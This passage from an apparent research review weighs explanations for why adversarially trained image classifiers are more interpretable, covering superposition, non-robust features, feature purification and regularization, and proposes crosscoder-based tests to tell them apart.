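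The study would also need to estimate interference itself. For each feature that reappears across seeds, researchers could add up the other active features' contributions to its readout, on both ordinary and attacked images. If the superposition explanation is right, these sums should be smaller in the robust network, especially under attack. Nearly parallel directions would need careful treatment, because an SAE can split one feature into several of them and create overlap that the network doesn't have. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* suggests penalizing large SAE weights to get more repeatable directions.

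Bereska and colleagues propose training one joint SAE on both networks to compare their features. Each dictionary entry would then have a counterpart in the other network, which avoids matching separate dictionaries that differ by seed. The comparison could show whether adversarial training removes features, adds variants of existing ones or replaces them with different ones.

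## Could robust models be easier to read because they use different features?

Adversarial training might reduce the overlap between features and also change which features a network uses, or how cleanly its neurons detect them. Those other changes could make a network more readable by themselves, so even a perfect measure of superposition wouldn't show why people find robust networks easier to read.

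### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker perturbs every image:

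average over (x, y) of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. As in the linear example of Tsipras and colleagues, a model trained normally uses both kinds of feature, while adversarial training penalizes using the non-robust ones.

This definition describes patterns in images, not how a layer stores them. A network could drop many non-robust features even if it never had more features than dimensions.

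If the explanation is right, robust networks are readable because the patterns they still use are mostly ones people also use. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a standard network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They also warn that methods that force explanations to look natural hide patterns the network uses. That criticism would apply to many aids used in feature visualization.

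They show how this could clean up gradients in a case with two classes, whose inputs follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best standard classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ, which gives a lot of weight to directions with little variance, even if the classes differ only slightly there. Adversarial training instead learns the covariance

Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

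where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as ε grows. Suppose μ is (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The standard gradient is then (1, 10), at an angle of 79 degrees to μ. If 1/λ is 0.1, the robust classifier behaves as if the variances were 1.19 and 0.14. Its gradient is (0.84, 0.73), only 35 degrees from μ, so it points much more directly from one class to the other.

### Removing the patterns from the images

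To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust dataset" from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until the second-to-last layer of a robust ResNet-50 produced nearly the same activations for both. They gave the altered image the label of the training image. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should then be useless for predicting the label, because the starting image was chosen without regard to that label. As a control, they built a "non-robust dataset" in the same way from a standard network.

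They then trained new networks on these images without any attacks. The table gives the percentage of original test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training images | Training | No attack | L2, ε = 0.25 | L2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Robust dataset | Standard | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
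| Non-robust dataset | Standard | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images gave the network a good deal of robustness, though much less than adversarial training did.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed photographs so that a standard network classified them as a chosen wrong class, then used that class as the label. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat". When they chose the wrong class at random, a network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In a stricter version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on their visible content would choose the wrong class on ordinary test images. Accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

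Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain this result. They suggest that adversarial perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. In the linear classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, for example, the best attack contains the genuine pattern of the target class along with interference from other classes. A new network could learn the genuine pattern from many such images. Gorton and Lewis don't test this, but the possibility means we can't use the mislabelled images to tell which explanation is right.

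The robust dataset can't show which explanation is right either. Anything missing from the robust network's second-to-last layer will also be missing from the new images, whether adversarial training removed it because it was fragile or because it overlapped with other features.

### How well has the robust-dataset result held up?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the robust-dataset experiment and tested the networks with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The network trained on the robust dataset classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. This attack was much stronger than the ones Ilyas and colleagues used. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the larger of their two limits. The two results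 are compatible, but the robustness from the dataset clearly doesn't extend to much larger perturbations.

Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust datasets still contain non-robust features. They also find that some attacks don't use features of the data. To identify these attacks, they tested each perturbation on four other networks trained in the same way from different random seeds. If it barely affected them, they called it an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a weakness of the original network. A large share of the successful weak attacks on a standard network were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used non-robust features. Adversarial training protected against both kinds of attack.

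Adversarial training does more than remove non-robust features. Bugs are also a plausible place to look for interference, because two networks trained from different seeds could arrange the same features in different directions. But Crawford and colleagues did not measure superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust CIFAR-10 images in four ways, three of which don't use labels. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and compared its accuracy with the accuracy they got when the network was trained the same way on ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases, robust images preserved 79% of the accuracy and non-robust images only 31%. Li and colleagues see non-robust features as shortcuts that work for a particular way of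 training. This view makes it more plausible that people wouldn't recognize those features. It also suggests that a standard network trained without labels might lack some of them, which would make it a useful comparison for studies of readability.

### Neurons with faint mixtures

Adversarial training might also keep a network's features and remove faint clutter from the neurons that detect them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove that this happens in a simple model. Each input is

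x = Mz + noise

where the columns of M are d perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space, and z has only about k entries that aren't zero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

After standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form:

w = (one feature direction) + (k/d) × (sum of all the other directions, each with a plus or minus sign)

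Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a dense mixture. Gradient descent creates it because each update moves the weights slightly in the direction that correlates with the label on average, and that direction includes every feature. The mixture never grows large enough to cause errors on ordinary inputs, so standard training does not remove it.

For example, let d be 10,000 and k be 30, and ignore the constants the theory leaves open. Each unwanted feature then has a weight of 0.003, and the whole mixture has a length of 0.3, compared with 1 for the main feature. An ordinary input of length 1 has only 30 active features with mixed signs, so the mixture typically changes the neuron's input by about 0.003. An attacker can activate all 10,000 features slightly, with signs that match the mixture. If this perturbation has a length of 0.1, the mixture changes the neuron's input by 0.03, which is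 ten times the change from the ordinary input, even though the perturbation is only a tenth as long.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training in this model reaches nearly perfect accuracy but almost no robustness, even with unlimited data and a penalty on large weights. Adversarial training that starts from this network makes it almost perfectly robust to small perturbations, while changing the weights by only a tiny fraction of their length. The network doesn't learn new robust features or drop non-robust ones.

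This differs from a fall in superposition because there was no superposition to begin with. The model has as many dimensions as features, and the features are perpendicular, but the neurons still mix them as a side effect of gradient descent. Allen-Zhu and Li chose perpendicular features partly to make this clear.

### How well does purification fit real networks?

Their pictures fit the theory. The first-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 look cleaner after adversarial training. For one neuron deeper in a ResNet, the visualization changes from a car surrounded by clutter to a plain car. They made such visualizations with plain gradient steps, as Engstrom and colleagues had done. Photographs could also be rebuilt from fewer active first-layer filters in robust networks than in standard ones. Rebuilding attacks on standard networks took many filters, more than rebuilding attacks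 on robust networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li also compared each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training. The weights stayed similar for most neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-34, as the theory predicts. But the design of the ResNet-34 experiment made this result more likely. They started adversarial training from the standard weights and stopped as soon as accuracy matched that of an ordinary robust network, because the neurons might otherwise have changed too much or even swapped places. The public ImageNet networks were trained from scratch, so their neurons may differ much more from those of standard networks.

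Purification explains one finding about neurons particularly well. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people predicted neurons' responses better in a robust network than in a standard one when shown synthetic pictures, but not when shown photographs. If a neuron also responds to faint pixel patterns, as in the earlier example, removing that response should make its synthetic picture cleaner but hardly change which photographs activate it.

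In the example above, the effect is far too small to explain why gradients in standard networks are often too noisy to show a feature. The mixture makes up only about 8% of the squared length of the neuron's weights, and therefore of its gradient while it is active. The noise would have to build up over many layers, but the proof covers only one hidden layer.

Purification also doesn't easily explain two results about robust networks. Chen and colleagues found that robust neurons detect simpler things, such as textures and colours, which suggests that some features change. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of robust networks more accurately. If the mixtures contribute as little to activations on photographs as the theory implies, removing them should hardly affect reconstruction error.

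### Is adversarial training just a good regularizer?

A regularizer is anything added to training that discourages needlessly complicated solutions. Adversarial training may be a regularizer that makes networks both more robust and easier to read, without either effect causing the other. For a small L2 limit, the worst-case loss around an image is approximately

L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖

so adversarial training resembles standard training with a penalty on the length of the input gradient. A network trained in this way responds less to small changes in the pixels, which makes it more robust. If most of the sensitivity it loses was to patterns with no clear meaning, its gradients and feature visualizations will also look cleaner.

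The best evidence for this view is that networks trained with other regularizers, such as gradient penalties or random noise, also have recognizable gradients. Bereska and colleagues list several more methods that link robustness and interpretability, including smoother explanations of individual predictions and lateral inhibition, in which neurons suppress their neighbours.

But regularizers differ a lot in their effects. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a penalty on large weights doesn't make the network robust. Dropout can make neurons more polysemantic. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The method protected mainly against adversarial bugs and much less against attacks that use non-robust features.

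Calling adversarial training a regularizer therefore explains little unless we specify what the training discourages. This view is close to that of Ilyas and colleagues if the training discourages sensitivity to fragile patterns, and close to purification if it discourages dense mixtures. Its most distinctive prediction comes from treating adversarial training as only a gradient penalty. In that case, a network trained with such a penalty should be as readable as an adversarially trained one with the same average gradient length and accuracy.

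### Dropping exactly the fragile features

In the August 2026 toy study, Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same number of dimensions. Superposition would then fall because the network uses different features.

The toy models have 100 features and 20 dimensions, like those of Gorton and Lewis. When all the features had the same strength, adversarially trained models dropped more of them than standard models did. Elimadi reports this for four levels of sparsity between 0.78 and 0.90, and chose them because the difference was consistent in that range.

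The dropped features also seemed to interfere more with the others. This is hard to interpret because Elimadi counts a feature as dropped when its direction is shorter than 0.01, but scales all directions to the same length before measuring interference. The angle of such a short direction may mean very little.

In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity. The standard model kept all 100 features at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

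The design almost guarantees this result. The attack can change the input by 10% of the average input's L2 length. At a sparsity of 0.88, each feature is active 12% of the time, so an average input has 3.6 active robust features. An active feature has a strength between 0.88 and 1 before scaling, and scaling raises this to about 5.6 for robust features. The average input length is about 10.3, so the attack radius is about 1.0.

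A non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2, and the attacker can add a false signal of 1.0, so no threshold can separate the real signal from the false one. An active robust feature is always at least 5.3, so the model can ignore a false signal of 1.0 and still detect the real one.

The non-robust features also have little effect on the loss. Leaving out one robust feature adds 0.12 × 31.9 ≈ 3.8 to the average squared error, where 31.9 is its mean square when active. Leaving out one non-robust feature adds 0.12 × 0.035 ≈ 0.004. Leaving out all 70 non-robust features adds about 0.3, less than a tenth of the increase from leaving out a single robust feature. In the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, non-robust features are highly predictive, so a network that stops using them becomes noticeably less accurate.

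The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training drops features because they are fragile or because they are unimportant. Elimadi could separate the two by giving errors on the small features 900 times as much weight in the loss, which would make them as valuable as the large ones. Varying the attack radius would also help. With a radius of 0.05, an attacker could no longer imitate a non-robust feature at full strength. If the model still dropped these features, interference would be a more likely reason.

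Elimadi acknowledges that rebuilding a list of numbers only approximates image classification, and that the models can be sensitive to the ratio between the two strengths. The chain is still plausible. In the structured experiment, it would reduce the number of features per dimension from 5 to 1.5, so some superposition would remain.

In larger networks, dropping non-robust features doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of features. A network could use the freed space for new robust features, which would fit the growth in effective features that Bereska and colleagues found in wide networks. This possibility is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation but not with Elimadi's chain.

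### Starting from monosemantic features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, studied the opposite direction, testing whether making features more monosemantic makes classifiers more robust. They compared the ordinary activations of a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled images with two alternatives. One was the code of a TopK SAE trained on those activations. The other came from a ResNet-18 trained with non-negative outputs, a constraint that makes the outputs sparse and tends to make each output activate for images from a single class.

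They trained a linear classifier on each set of features after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Features | Correct labels | 50% label noise | 90% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 56.4 | 34.4 |
| SAE | 66.2 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Non-negative | 66.7 | 62.3 | 48.1 |

The more monosemantic features did slightly worse when the labels were correct but much better when many were wrong. They also did better on test images with random noise or changes such as a different style. Keeping features non-negative during fine-tuning helped when there were few labelled images. In a language model, a similar method helped preserve earlier safety training during fine-tuning on one of two datasets but made little difference on the other.

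None of the image tests used adversarial attacks. As with fine-tuning on noise, good results under random changes provide little evidence about whether interference causes adversarial examples.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how monosemantic a feature is by the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class among them. A feature that responds to only one class is bound to help a classifier learn that class from unreliable labels. Like Dong and colleagues' consistency score, this measure penalizes texture detectors.

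Their toy example shows why sharing a dimension can still help. One layer stores only the feature x₁, and another stores x₁ − x₂, which packs two features into one dimension. With correct labels, the shared dimension separates the classes better because it carries information about both features. When at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, x₁ alone separates them better. This supports a link between superposition and sensitivity to noise, but this example doesn't include an attacker either.

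Adding PGD attacks to these experiments would be easy. The non-negative network would be more informative to attack, because the SAE leaves the original network unchanged, so an attacker could still exploit any weakness in how that network turns pixels into activations.

### What would separate the explanations?

The explanations agree that robust networks should have cleaner gradients, but they differ on what happens to the features.

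| Explanation | Main change | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Less superposition | Features interfere less | Usually falls |
| Loss of non-robust features | Fragile patterns disappear | Can fall or rise |
| Purification | Neurons lose faint mixtures | Stays the same |
| Regularization | Small input changes have less effect | No clear prediction |

The joint SAE that Bereska and colleagues propose could test these predictions. A crosscoder is a version of this idea that *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses to compare language models. It encodes the activations of both networks on the same input into one sparse code, then rebuilds each network's activations with a separate decoder. Every dictionary entry therefore has a direction in the standard network, dₛ, and one in the robust network, dᵣ. Their lengths show where the feature belongs:

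robust share = ‖dᵣ‖ / (‖dₛ‖ + ‖dᵣ‖)

A share near 0 means that only the standard network uses the feature, and a share near 1/2 means that both do.

For each feature that adversarial training removed, researchers could then measure how well it predicts the class, how small a perturbation reverses it, and how much it overlaps with other features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, fragility should predict which features disappear, even among features with similar overlap. If superposition is the main cause, overlap should predict which ones disappear among equally fragile features. Purification implies that few features disappear. People could also try to name the removed features without knowing which network they came from.

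The method can misclassify features. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* warns that an L1 penalty can make shared features look as if they belong to one network, and uses a form of TopK instead. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that when two networks differ a lot, a standard crosscoder can make the opposite error, classifying many features as shared even though each feature's directions in the two networks have almost nothing in common. This is another reason to compare networks that started from the same trained weights. The crosscoder's training data should also include attacked images, because dense mixtures are nearly inactive on ordinary ones.

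A more direct test would be to reduce superposition without adversarial training and check whether people find the network easier to read. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this in real networks. Bereska and colleagues propose limiting superposition through the architecture. Such a change could also affect accuracy or the kinds of features a network learns, so the networks being compared would need to be similar in both respects.

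The public, robust version of CIFAR-10 from Ilyas and colleagues allows the reverse test, because it removes many fragile patterns without changing the training method. If networks trained on it have clearer neurons but just as many features per dimension, the choice of features would matter more for readability than superposition does. If the neurons are no clearer, the result would be harder to interpret, because the images still contain some non-robust features.

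Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of purification implies that dense mixtures will return if a purified network goes back to standard training. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a robust ResNet-50 on unperturbed photographs and track the same neurons during training. If purification is the main reason robust models have cleaner visualizations, the visualizations should become noisy again while the photographs that activate each neuron stay nearly the same.
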